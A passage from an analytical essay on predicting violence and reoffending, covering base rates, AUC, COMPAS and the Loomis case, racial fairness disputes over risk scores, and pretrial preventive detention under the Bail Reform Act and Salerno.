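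Narrowing the group further helped only a little. The highest rate of violence, 6.2%, was among youths whom staff had referred to a psychiatrist as potentially violent. They accounted for only 15% of the violence, so an index limited to them would have missed most of it. Predicting any parole violation instead raised the base rate to 39.9%, but those violations included property crimes and other lesser offences, for which long preventive confinement is much harder to defend. Livermore and colleagues noted that researchers could already identify groups in the general population of whom 50% to 80% would soon commit some crime, yet the state left them free.

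### Cut-off scores and AUC

Most instruments produce a score, so someone has to choose the point at which a person counts as dangerous. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer harmless people but misses more dangerous ones. Von Hirsch recounts how the psychologist Albert Rosen demonstrated this in 1954 with an imaginary index for predicting suicide among 12,000 psychiatric patients, 40 of whom would kill themselves. With a cut-off that correctly classified 75% of the suicidal patients and 75% of the others, the index identified 30 of the 40 but also wrongly flagged 2,990 patients. With a higher cut-off, it identified 24 and wrongly flagged 1,196. With the highest cut-off, which correctly classified 99.5% of the patients who were not suicidal, it identified one of the 40 and wrongly flagged 60.

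Researchers usually summarise an instrument's performance across all possible cut-offs by the "area under the curve" (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of harmless people wrongly picked out, with a point for each cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to be violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

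A judge assesses one person rather than choosing between two such people. That person may come from a group where harmless people outnumber violent ones by fifty to one, and AUC does not change with the size of that majority. If scores among killers and non-killers followed bell curves of equal width, Livermore and colleagues' imaginary test would have an AUC of about 0.99, but its PPV would still be below 2%.

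AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether people given a risk of, say, 30% reoffend about 30% of the time. Suppose an instrument reported double everyone's true risk, so that 10% became 20% and 30% became 60%. It would rank people in the same order as an accurate instrument and so have the same AUC, but it would push many of them over a 50% threshold for detention.

### Could an expert do better?

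Even an experienced psychiatrist may not be able to tell which high scorers are really dangerous. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who co-wrote the 1968 article, had been examining claims that clinicians can make such distinctions since the 1950s. In his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, he insisted that clinicians record their forecasts and count how many come true. An honest clinician, he wrote, has to ask, "Am I doing better than I could do by flipping pennies?" By 1968, Livermore and colleagues knew of about sixty studies comparing clinical prediction with scoring rules, and only one well-designed study clearly favoured the clinicians. The studies covered predictions of behaviour generally, not just violence.

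According to von Hirsch, Meehl and Rosen estimated in 1955 that the predicted behavior would need a base rate close to 50% for an instrument to be relatively free of false positives. Expertise does not remove this difficulty, because if one person in a thousand is a killer, the base rate is the same whether a psychiatrist or a test makes the prediction.

Von Hirsch describes an experiment in which Hakeem gave summaries of 200 parolees' cases to ten parole officers and ten people with no parole experience. Half of the parolees had gone back to prison for violations. The inexperienced people made substantially more accurate predictions, and the two groups together identified fewer of the successful parolees than they would have by guessing at random. The officers did not meet the parolees, so they may do better in their normal work. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect experts to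 correct an instrument's mistakes.

### What reviews of the instruments found

Researchers have since tested many scored instruments on people leaving prisons and hospitals. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples covering 24,827 people, about 24% of whom offended over an average of four years. Of the people the violence instruments rated as moderate or high risk, 41% later committed a violent offence. A judge who thought it equally bad to detain someone who would not commit a violent offence and to release someone who would should not have detained people on that rating alone. The corresponding figures were 23% for sexual offences and 52% for any offence, according to the National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*.

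Fazel and colleagues concluded that the instruments were highly accurate at identifying low-risk people, but that the evidence did not support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release. The instruments' accuracy with low-risk people is less impressive than it sounds, because about three-quarters of the people in the samples did not offend. An official who declared everyone safe would have been right about three times in four.

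In *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014) examined nine widely used instruments and found that the rate of violence among people rated "high risk" varied substantially between studies. The PPV formula gives reason to expect this, because base rates vary too. The percentage in an instrument's manual may therefore be badly wrong for the people a particular court sees.

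A later review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), examined 50 studies of 36 instruments, covering 10,460 patients discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. Average AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 for Static-99, the scale for sex offenders, to 0.72 for H10, which scores ten facts about a patient's history. These instruments do better than chance, but most of the studies are little help to a court deciding whether to detain someone, because 41 of the 50 reported only AUC and just one reported calibration.

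Across nine studies, sensitivity for violent reoffending ranged from 33% to 80%, specificity from 55% to 85%, and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people predicted to reoffend violently who did so, from 30% to 74%. The highest PPVs probably reflect high base rates as much as good instruments. Ogonah and colleagues put the rate of reconviction for violence at about 12% within two years of discharge. At that base rate, even an instrument with the highest sensitivity and specificity in these studies would have a PPV of only about 42%.

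Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, but cautioned that the rating scale came from general medicine and might be too strict for research on crime. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* (2025), a plan for a further review, notes that most research has been on offenders and forensic patients, with less on civil patients. If violence is rarer among civil patients, as seems likely, a PPV measured on offenders would be too high for an ordinary commitment hearing.

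### Mistakes that nobody sees

All these studies depended on people being free to offend. Once a state confines people because of a prediction, it loses most of its ability to check that prediction. The public learns of the mistake when a parole board releases a man who then kills someone, but a man kept in prison who would have committed no further crimes cannot prove that he was safe to release. Von Hirsch argued that officials therefore see evidence of only one kind of mistake and respond by confining more people. They also have a career incentive to do so, since the public blames them for releasing a murderer but rarely for holding someone harmless.

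Confinement also makes it harder to tell when someone has become safe. A man who used to get into fights when drunk may be peaceful in a secure hospital because he has changed, or because he has no access to alcohol there.

One way to check the predictions would be to release a random sample of the people judged dangerous and see what they did. Von Hirsch doubted that this would work for violent crime, which is so rare that the state would have to release a great many people to learn much. If 5% of them would commit a violent offence, for example, a sample of 40 would produce two offences on average but could easily produce none or four. Random release would also be unfair to everyone left inside, and it would alarm the public. (Court rulings have occasionally forced large releases, which gave researchers a rough version of the experiment.)

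Some apparent false positives are not mistakes. In 47 of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, researchers measured reoffending by new offences or recidivism, mostly using official records, so a patient who attacked someone without getting caught could count as harmless. Supervision or treatment may also have stopped a patient from becoming violent, and researchers cannot easily distinguish that success from a false alarm. Published false positive rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, though Miller and Morris point out that violent crimes go unrecorded less often than property crimes.

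### Was the harmless person misjudged?

Miller and Morris also objected to the way people use the term "false positive". They argued that calling someone dangerous describes his present condition and does not forecast a particular act. Their comparison was with the unexploded bombs that people kept finding in London after the war. Very few went off, but nobody would say that a bomb had been harmless because it happened not to explode. In the same way, they thought, a man who belongs to a group with a one-in-three risk of violence is dangerous now, whether or not he ever hurts anyone. (One in three was the best they believed anyone could achieve in long-term predictions of violence.)

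Whether a man attacks anyone next year depends partly on whom he meets and who provokes him. If he stays out of trouble only because his rival moves to another city, it would be odd to conclude that he was never a risk. A psychiatrist who judged him dangerous on good evidence reasoned correctly, just as a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry.

But the comparison with bombs assumes that everyone in the group carries the risk. Three men with an average risk of one in three might each have a one-in-three chance of attacking someone, or one might be certain to attack while the other two never would. A scoring rule would give them the same score either way, and nobody could tell from the number of attacks in the group which description was true.

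Meyerson holds that a high-risk group consists of people who certainly will reoffend and people who certainly will not, and that a figure such as 75% reflects only our inability to tell them apart. This claim is too strong if chance plays a real part in violence. But her objection requires only that some people have a much lower risk than their score suggests. Miller and Morris conceded that an "eternally docile individual" could, through bad luck, meet all the criteria for a high-risk group. They believed that risk varied little within such groups but offered no evidence.

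Even if every man in the group carries the same risk, that does not change how high the risk must be to justify detention. Detaining three men who each have a one-in-three risk of violence takes away the liberty of all three to prevent, on average, one of them from being violent. That is a reason for caution that does not apply to defusing bombs, which have no liberty to lose. Miller and Morris accepted a limit of this kind, since they would not let a prediction lengthen a man's punishment beyond what he would deserve without the prediction. Their argument therefore gives little support to keeping him in prison after he has served the longest sentence he deserves.

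Their view also makes good records more important. If years of peaceful life after release do not count against the judgment that a man was dangerous, nothing he does can refute it. The only possible check is the rate of violence in his whole group, which a state cannot measure if it detains the whole group.

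## Risk scores in sentencing

Many American judges see a risk score before they pass sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used risk assessment at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. Judges usually see the score as a label or a rank, without the base rate or the positive predictive value (PPV), and have to work out what it means for one defendant.

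### How a score is built

Virginia's scoring sheet for nonviolent offenders is a typical example. To build it, the state's sentencing commission took a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders who had either avoided incarceration or recently been released. It checked which recorded facts were associated with a new felony conviction within three years. These included age, gender, employment, marital status, the type of offence, recent arrests and earlier convictions. Facts more strongly linked to reoffending carry more points.

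The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, which would free beds for violent offenders serving longer terms. The commission therefore set the cut-off score so that the lowest-scoring 25% fell below it, which it could do without deciding how much risk was acceptable.

In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in the risk assessment sheet after a conviction. The judge receives a cover page with the recommended range of sentences and, just below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked if the defendant scored below the cut-off. The score itself is on a later page. It ranks the defendant against others but doesn't give a rate of reoffending. Virginia also has an instrument for sex offenders, on which a high enough score raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%.

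COMPAS, one of the most widely used commercial instruments, scores defendants from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each score ranks the defendant against a norm group, a sample of people the developer has already assessed. A man whose answers put him in the top tenth of that group scores 10. The same answers would give him a lower score against a group of more serious offenders, although he would be no less likely to reoffend.

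Northpointe (now called equivant), the developer of COMPAS, treats its formula as a trade secret. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that most of the 137 items in the COMPAS questionnaire concern an offender's needs and do not count towards his risk score, though some outsiders have assumed that all of them count. Stevenson and Doleac say that researchers have built tools with only two inputs that predict as well as COMPAS, so the secret formula is probably not unusually accurate.

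Labels can also hide how low a risk is. Sommerer (2018), in *The presumption of innocence's Janus head in data driven government*, points out that when courts use COMPAS for bail, it labels an 8% likelihood of arrest for a violent crime as high risk.

### State v. Loomis

The leading case on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

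The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also contained a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

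Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe would not disclose how it weighed his answers. He also said that the court had sentenced him based on group data instead of as an individual, and that COMPAS wrongly took gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it noted that Loomis's report listed 21 questions with his answers, including his 12 previous arrests, and that he could have corrected any mistakes. But this gave him only a limited chance to challenge the score, because he could have shown that somebody had miscounted his arrests but not that 12 arrests should have added fewer points.

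The court reasoned that because men reoffend more often than women, an instrument that ignored gender would misjudge both. Figures from Broward County, Florida, support this. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated as high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. The county did not use the version of COMPAS that Northpointe offers for women.

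The court answered the complaint about group data by limiting what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender would be safe under supervision in the community, provided that it does not settle the question, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry five written warnings:

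- The developer has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
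- Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

These rules are hard to apply together. A judge may use the score to decide whether a defendant would be safe in the community but not whether to imprison him, and when the choice is between probation and prison, those are nearly the same question. Loomis's judge had mentioned the score while ruling out probation. The court let the sentence stand largely because the judge later said that he would have imposed the same one without the score, a claim that is almost impossible to test. Justice Abrahamson, in a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, agreed with the result but wrote that judges who consider such a tool must record a meaningful process of reasoning.

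Using the score also led to double counting. The trial judge treated it as confirming what Loomis's history already suggested, but COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so his twelve arrests counted against him both directly and through the score. The warnings do not address double counting or specify how far a judge should discount a score. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

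### From the group to the individual

Critics of actuarial prediction made the group-data objection long before Loomis did. If 30 of every 100 men with a certain score reoffend, no one can tell from the score which 30 will. Wisconsin's corrections department says, for example, that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent.

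In 2007, the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke tried to measure how uncertain a predicted reoffending rate is for one person. They used a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true rate in 95 samples out of 100. If 30 people in a sample of 100 reoffend, their formula gives a range of about 22% to 40%. To apply the formula to individuals, they set the sample size to one, which widened the range for a 30% rate to about 2% to 90%. They concluded that ranges this wide made predictions about individuals virtually meaningless.

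Statisticians objected strongly. Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid reviewed the argument in 2015, found it seriously mistaken and thought it should play no role in the debate. A confidence interval reflects how much researchers have learned about a rate from the people they studied. Setting the sample size to one describes what they would know after watching a single person, but the 30% came from watching a hundred. Putting 30% into the formula for one person also makes little sense, because a sample of one can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. The single-person interval would be just as wide if the researchers had followed a million people. If the argument were valid, it would also discredit most statistical prediction in medicine.

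The 30% is still an uncertain estimate of the defendant's risk. With a sample of 100, the true rate may be 22% or 40%, which matters if the law sets a threshold between them. The estimate also depends on which group he is compared with. Men with his score may reoffend at a rate of 30%, those with his score and a steady job at 15%, and those with his score and a drinking problem at 45%. If he has both the job and the drinking problem, these statistics don't determine which rate applies to him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Two instruments can therefore give the same man quite different risks even if both are well calibrated.

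Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a computed risk score in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the instrument does not consider. Disagreeing is reasonable if, for example, a man has just had a stroke and can barely walk. It is less promising as a general remedy, because clinicians have rarely predicted more accurately than scoring rules.

### Statistical evidence

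Some philosophers think that a group rate is the wrong kind of evidence, however precise it is. In a well-known example that Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed in 1986, a taxi driving wildly at night forces Mrs Smith to swerve into a parked car. She cannot tell whose taxi it was, but six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab. Red Cab is more likely than not to be responsible, yet most people feel that a court should not make it pay on that evidence alone.

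Thomson argued that good evidence has to be causally connected to the fact in dispute. A witness who says the taxi was red probably says so because it was red. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis would have been the same whichever taxi had caused the crash, so a court that relied on it would be gambling with the company's money.

Thomson accepted evidence of an event's causes, such as a motive, as well as traces the event left behind. A future robbery has left no traces, so a risk score can meet this standard only through evidence of causes. Some items on a risk scale are therefore better evidence than others. A man's heroin addiction may lead him to steal again, whereas being unmarried may simply be more common among people who steal. Scales generally award points for both, because their designers look for correlations and need not know which factors cause crime.

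The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, arguing that even individualised evidence relies on it. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see something clearly in good light are usually right about it. A judge who refuses probation because a man has absconded twice assumes that people who have absconded tend to do it again. Schauer saw nothing wrong with generalising as such, but he did not think every accurate generalisation was acceptable, and he treated race as a special case.

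Schauer's argument is persuasive when the question is about risk. Mrs Smith's case was about which taxi forced her off the road, so a court should want evidence that points to a particular taxi. But a judge who asks how likely a man is to reoffend is asking for a probability, and the rate among similar people is a sensible place to start. The judge's own impression of him would also be a generalisation, but one that nobody has checked. The group-to-individual objection is therefore a weak reason to ignore risk scores, though it is a good reason to be careful about how much of someone's liberty depends on them.

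It also matters whether the defendant could have avoided the facts that count against him. He did not choose his age or sex, and although he chose to commit his earlier crimes, he cannot undo them now. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, argue that an old record, though accurate, can mislead about someone who has since changed. They propose limits on the weight of older records and a right to re-evaluation in light of personal change. These measures need not make predictions less accurate, because old convictions may predict less than recent ones. Where old convictions do still predict well, a court would have to accept some loss of accuracy.

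### COMPAS and race

The best-known dispute about risk scores began in May 2016, two months before the decision in *Loomis*. ProPublica had obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It followed 7,214 people for two years, counted a new arrest as reoffending, and grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk".

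| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with higher-risk scores who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk.

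Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison. It argued that a judge does not know who will reoffend, so she needs a given score to indicate the same risk for everyone, and that the positive predictive values for the two groups were close. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the same data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated across the two races, but that the gap in error rates persisted whatever cutoff score she used.

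Both sides had described the data correctly, and Chouldechova showed why. If p is a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, then:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 50%, 500 will reoffend. An instrument with a false negative rate of 40% misses 200 of them and flags the other 300. If its positive predictive value (PPV) is 60%, those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, including 200 who will not reoffend. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 defendants who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.

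In another group of 1,000 people, the base rate is 30%, and the instrument has the same PPV and false negative rate as before. It flags 180 of the 300 people who will reoffend. To keep its PPV at 60%, it must flag 300 people in all, including 120 of the 700 who will not reoffend. Its false positive rate is therefore only 17%, which differs from the first group's rate because the base rates differ. Whenever two groups have different base rates, an imperfect instrument with the same PPV for both must have different false positive rates, different false negative rates or both.

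Different base rates account for much of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found between black and white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for both groups in Broward County, the different base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%.

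ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data that inflated the overall rate of reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected the rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the positive predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity in those rates remains.

The disparity can cause harm even when it can be explained. Chouldechova considered a simple policy under which a high score brings a longer sentence. If a high score added two years, then with Broward County's error rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about five months more on average than their white counterparts. If a high score brought a place on a treatment programme instead, black defendants would be more likely to receive help they did not need, which is a much smaller wrong.

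A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants than for white ones. It would then treat two people with the same predicted risk differently because of their race, which American constitutional law would almost certainly forbid.

The base rates may be misleading because they count arrests. If police arrest black people more often than white people for the same behaviour, the figures of 51% and 39% partly measure policing, and people with the same score may not behave the same way. In *Fairness Deconstructed*, Movva (2021) criticises researchers for reading arrest data as facts about individuals when they also describe how the police treat different groups. Neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's can detect this problem, since both rely on arrests. Movva adds that a fair score does not guarantee a fair decision, because judges may ignore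 it or use it differently for different people.

### What judges in Virginia did

Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges used Virginia's risk scores after the state introduced them. They compared nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were similar except that only the first group was recommended for diversion from jail or prison. Offenders with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they still diverted fewer than half of the offenders who received it.

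Stevenson and Doleac then compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders ineligible for scoring as a control group. Judges imprisoned nonviolent offenders about as much as before, but shifted jail and prison time from low scorers to high scorers. This shift should have reduced crime if the scores had given judges new information. The researchers found no robust evidence that crime fell, and judges seemed to rely less on the scores over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again reported no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

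One possible reason is that the scores were not very informative. Even under ideal conditions, predictions could explain less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although the scores did sort many defendants into groups with higher and lower reoffending rates. Another possible reason is that prison made high-risk offenders more likely to reoffend, cancelling out the benefit of confining them. The evidence did not support this, since imprisonment reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

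The instrument for sex offenders could only raise the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape became shorter on average after the state adopted it. Many judges said in interviews that a bad release is worse for them than a needless detention, and Stevenson and Doleac raise the possibility that a low score protected judges from political blame for leniency. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s.

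A study found no evidence that risk scores changed racial disparities in sentencing across the state, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Testing the scoring instrument alone would not have revealed this difference in leniency.

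### Why youth counts both ways

The clearest pattern in Virginia was judges' leniency toward young defendants. Risk scoring still made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones, and made their sentences 12% longer. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

Young people commit more crime than older people, so almost every instrument weights youth heavily. In Broward County, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to receive a medium or high score, even after ProPublica adjusted for their criminal records and later offending. Stevenson and Slobogin estimated in 2018 that age accounted for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violence.

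Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed under the age of 18, describing young people as immature, vulnerable to pressure from their friends and still forming their characters. A 19-year-old who joins a robbery because his friends dared him is less to blame than a 40-year-old who planned it. But the impulsiveness that makes him less blameworthy also makes him more likely to reoffend, and a judge cannot give full effect to both considerations in one prison term.

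A judge who sees only a risk score may read "high risk" as a sign of bad character when it mainly reflects the defendant's youth. She might reduce the sentence because he is young and then increase it because of his score, without realising that she has counted his age both for and against him. Stevenson and Slobogin recommended telling judges how much of the score comes from age. This would be more useful than leaving age out of the formula, which would make the scores understate the risk from young defendants and overstate it for old ones.

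The conflict is less severe for short restrictions than for long ones. Most people commit fewer crimes as they get older, so a high score at 19 may justify close supervision for two years but is a poor reason to keep someone in prison until he is 40.

### Validation and the current law

Studies of whether COMPAS predicts accurately have had mixed results. The court in *Loomis* cited a New York study that found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory, and a 2007 report for California's prison system that found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 California study found an AUC of 0.70, a conventional minimum, for the general scale, but the violence scale scored below that. ProPublica obtained a comparable figure of about 0.64 in Broward County. An instrument can also become less accurate as conditions change. If a state improves its drug treatment, for example, a score built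 on older records will overstate the risk of the people who now receive that treatment.

More recent work looks at more than accuracy. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that prediction systems improve social outcomes as "slim or inconsistent at best", and argues that evaluators should test how decisions and outcomes change once officials start using a tool. It also distinguishes a person's risk from how much an intervention would change that risk. Suppose a treatment programme with one place would reduce one man's chance of reoffending from 60% to 55%, and another's from 40% to 20%. A court that gives the place to the riskier man prevents less crime. Ordinary risk scores do not estimate how much treatment would reduce each man's risk, so a court cannot choose correctly from the scores alone.

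American law still leaves most rules on the use of risk scores in sentencing to the states, and *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, while Indiana's Supreme Court allowed judges to use scores in deciding how an offender served a sentence but not how long it should be. In Virginia, by contrast, the risk instrument for sex offenders does affect sentence length.

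Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The characteristics listed as examples in the Act's preamble include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime.

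The word "solely" probably leaves most sentencing instruments outside the ban. They count previous convictions, which are verifiable facts, and a judge considers the score alongside the rest of the case. A checklist a probation officer adds up by hand may not be an AI system under the Act. The Act separately classes as high-risk certain systems that law enforcement authorities use to predict reoffending without relying solely on profiling. It permits these systems, subject to duties such as human oversight, which do not yet apply. The ban would clearly cover software that flagged a man with no criminal record as a likely burglar because of his debts and address. It is much less clear whether it would cover a system that gave a convicted burglar a few points for his record and many more for his debts.

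## Preventive detention before trial and without charge

American courts hold some defendants before trial because of crimes they might commit in the meantime. Unlike people given risk scores at sentencing, these defendants have not been convicted of the crime they are charged with, and they may be innocent. India goes further and holds people without charging them.

For most of American history, the official purpose of bail was to ensure that defendants returned for trial. Judges who thought a defendant was dangerous often set bail higher than he could pay, without giving the real reason. According to the National Center for State Courts, judges had no authority to detain someone openly for public safety until 1970, when a statute for the District of Columbia allowed it. Congress extended the power to all federal courts in the Bail Reform Act of 1984.

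### How the Bail Reform Act works

Suppose federal prosecutors charge the shop robber. Under the Act, as printed in the United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), the judge must release him on his promise to return unless he might then flee or endanger someone. If he might, she looks for the least restrictive conditions that would deal with the risk, such as a curfew, treatment for drinking or an order to keep away from the shop's staff. She may not keep him in jail by setting bail he cannot pay.

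She can detain him only after a hearing, and prosecutors can request one on grounds of general dangerousness only if the case involves:

- a crime of violence, sex trafficking, or a listed terrorism offence with a maximum sentence of ten years or more
- an offence that carries life imprisonment or death
- a drug offence with a maximum of ten years or more
- any felony, if the defendant has two or more earlier convictions for offences of the kinds above
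- any other felony that involves a child victim, a firearm or other dangerous weapon, or a failure to register as a sex offender.

(A serious risk that he will flee or threaten a witness also allows a hearing, whatever the charge.)

The court holds the detention hearing at the defendant's first appearance, unless the defence asks for up to five days to prepare or the prosecution for up to three. The defendant stays in custody during any delay. He has a right to a lawyer, and he may testify, call witnesses and cross-examine any who appear. The rules of evidence for criminal trials do not apply, so the prosecutor may summarise what a witness would say instead of calling the witness. The judge considers the charge, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's history and the danger he would pose if released. To detain him as dangerous, the judge needs clear and convincing evidence that no conditions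 of release would reasonably assure other people's safety.

The Act does not specify how probable or how serious the feared crime must be. Slobogin listed four parts of a prediction, and the Act deals carefully with only one of them, whether a milder measure would be enough.

For some defendants, the judge must instead start by presuming that no conditions of release will be enough. This presumption applies if there is probable cause to believe that the defendant committed a drug offence punishable by ten years or more in prison, used a gun in a violent crime, or committed one of many offences against children. It would apply to the robber if his imitation gun had been real. A similar presumption applies to someone recently convicted of a listed offence that he committed while on pretrial release. Defendants can rebut both presumptions, and courts generally hold that the government must still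 persuade the judge to detain them. Even so, a drug charge counts against a defendant from the start, though it is weak evidence that he will hurt anyone.

### United States v. Salerno

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether preventive detention before trial was constitutional. Prosecutors alleged that Anthony Salerno was the boss of the Genovese crime family in New York and that Vincent Cafaro was one of its captains. They relied heavily on wiretapped conversations and on two witnesses who would testify that Salerno had taken part in conspiracies to murder. Salerno offered character witnesses and a doctor's letter. Cafaro dismissed the recordings as "tough talk". The trial judge detained both men, reasoning that the family's businesses would fail without constant attention, so its leaders would keep running them as before, using threats, beatings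 and murder.

An appeals court held that the state may never jail someone before trial simply to prevent future crimes. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The state may not punish a person before convicting him, but detention is not always punishment.
2. Unless the legislature meant to punish, a restriction is regulation if it has some other rational purpose and is not excessive for that purpose.
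3. Congress meant to prevent crimes by people on release, which is a legitimate purpose. The detention is not excessive, because the Act covers only serious charges, requires a prompt hearing, relies on another statute to limit the wait for trial, and keeps detainees apart from convicts where practicable.
4. Regulation for public safety can outweigh a person's liberty. The state already detains enemy aliens in wartime, some immigrants awaiting deportation, and people whose mental illness makes them dangerous.
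5. Here the state's interest is especially strong, since it must prove that a particular arrested person is a threat that no condition of release can meet. The Act is therefore constitutional.

The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. Salerno and Cafaro challenged the Act as a whole, so they had to show that it could never be applied lawfully. The Court held only that the Act could be applied lawfully in some cases, and it set no minimum level of risk. It also did not decide when detention would become long enough to count as punishment.

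Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, attacked the second step with a hypothetical. Suppose Congress found that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, and that much of it happens at night. It could then impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on everyone without a job, and by the majority's reasoning the curfew would be mere regulation because its purpose was safety and not punishment. The example does not quite refute Rehnquist, who also required the state's interest to outweigh the person's liberty, so a court could still strike down the curfew. But the protection would then come entirely from that weighing, not from the distinction between regulation and punishment, and Rehnquist gave no standard for the weighing beyond the features of this one statute.

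Marshall's other argument is harder to answer. If a judge detains a defendant as dangerous and a jury then acquits him, the state must release him, even though the evidence about his future may not have changed. Yet in law he was just as innocent the day before the trial. Marshall concluded that the indictment was being used as evidence that the defendant would soon commit some other crime. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately on similar grounds. He was willing to consider brief detention of someone who was virtually certain to kill a group of people. But he thought evidence that strong should justify detention whether or not a prosecutor had charged the person with something else.

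The facts of the case were awkward for the government. While it was asking the Supreme Court to uphold Cafaro's detention, it agreed to release him on a $1 million bond because he had become an informant. Marshall thought this showed how easily officials could use a finding of dangerousness to pressure a defendant. By the time of the decision, Salerno had been sentenced to 100 years in another case, but the authorities had not yet made him start serving the sentence.

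### Telling regulation from punishment

Rehnquist took his test from *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), a case about men who lost their citizenship for leaving the country to avoid military service. That decision listed seven considerations, and he used the last two, whether a restriction has another purpose and whether it is excessive for that purpose. The other five ask:

- whether the measure physically restrains people or imposes some other disability
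- whether history has regarded it as punishment
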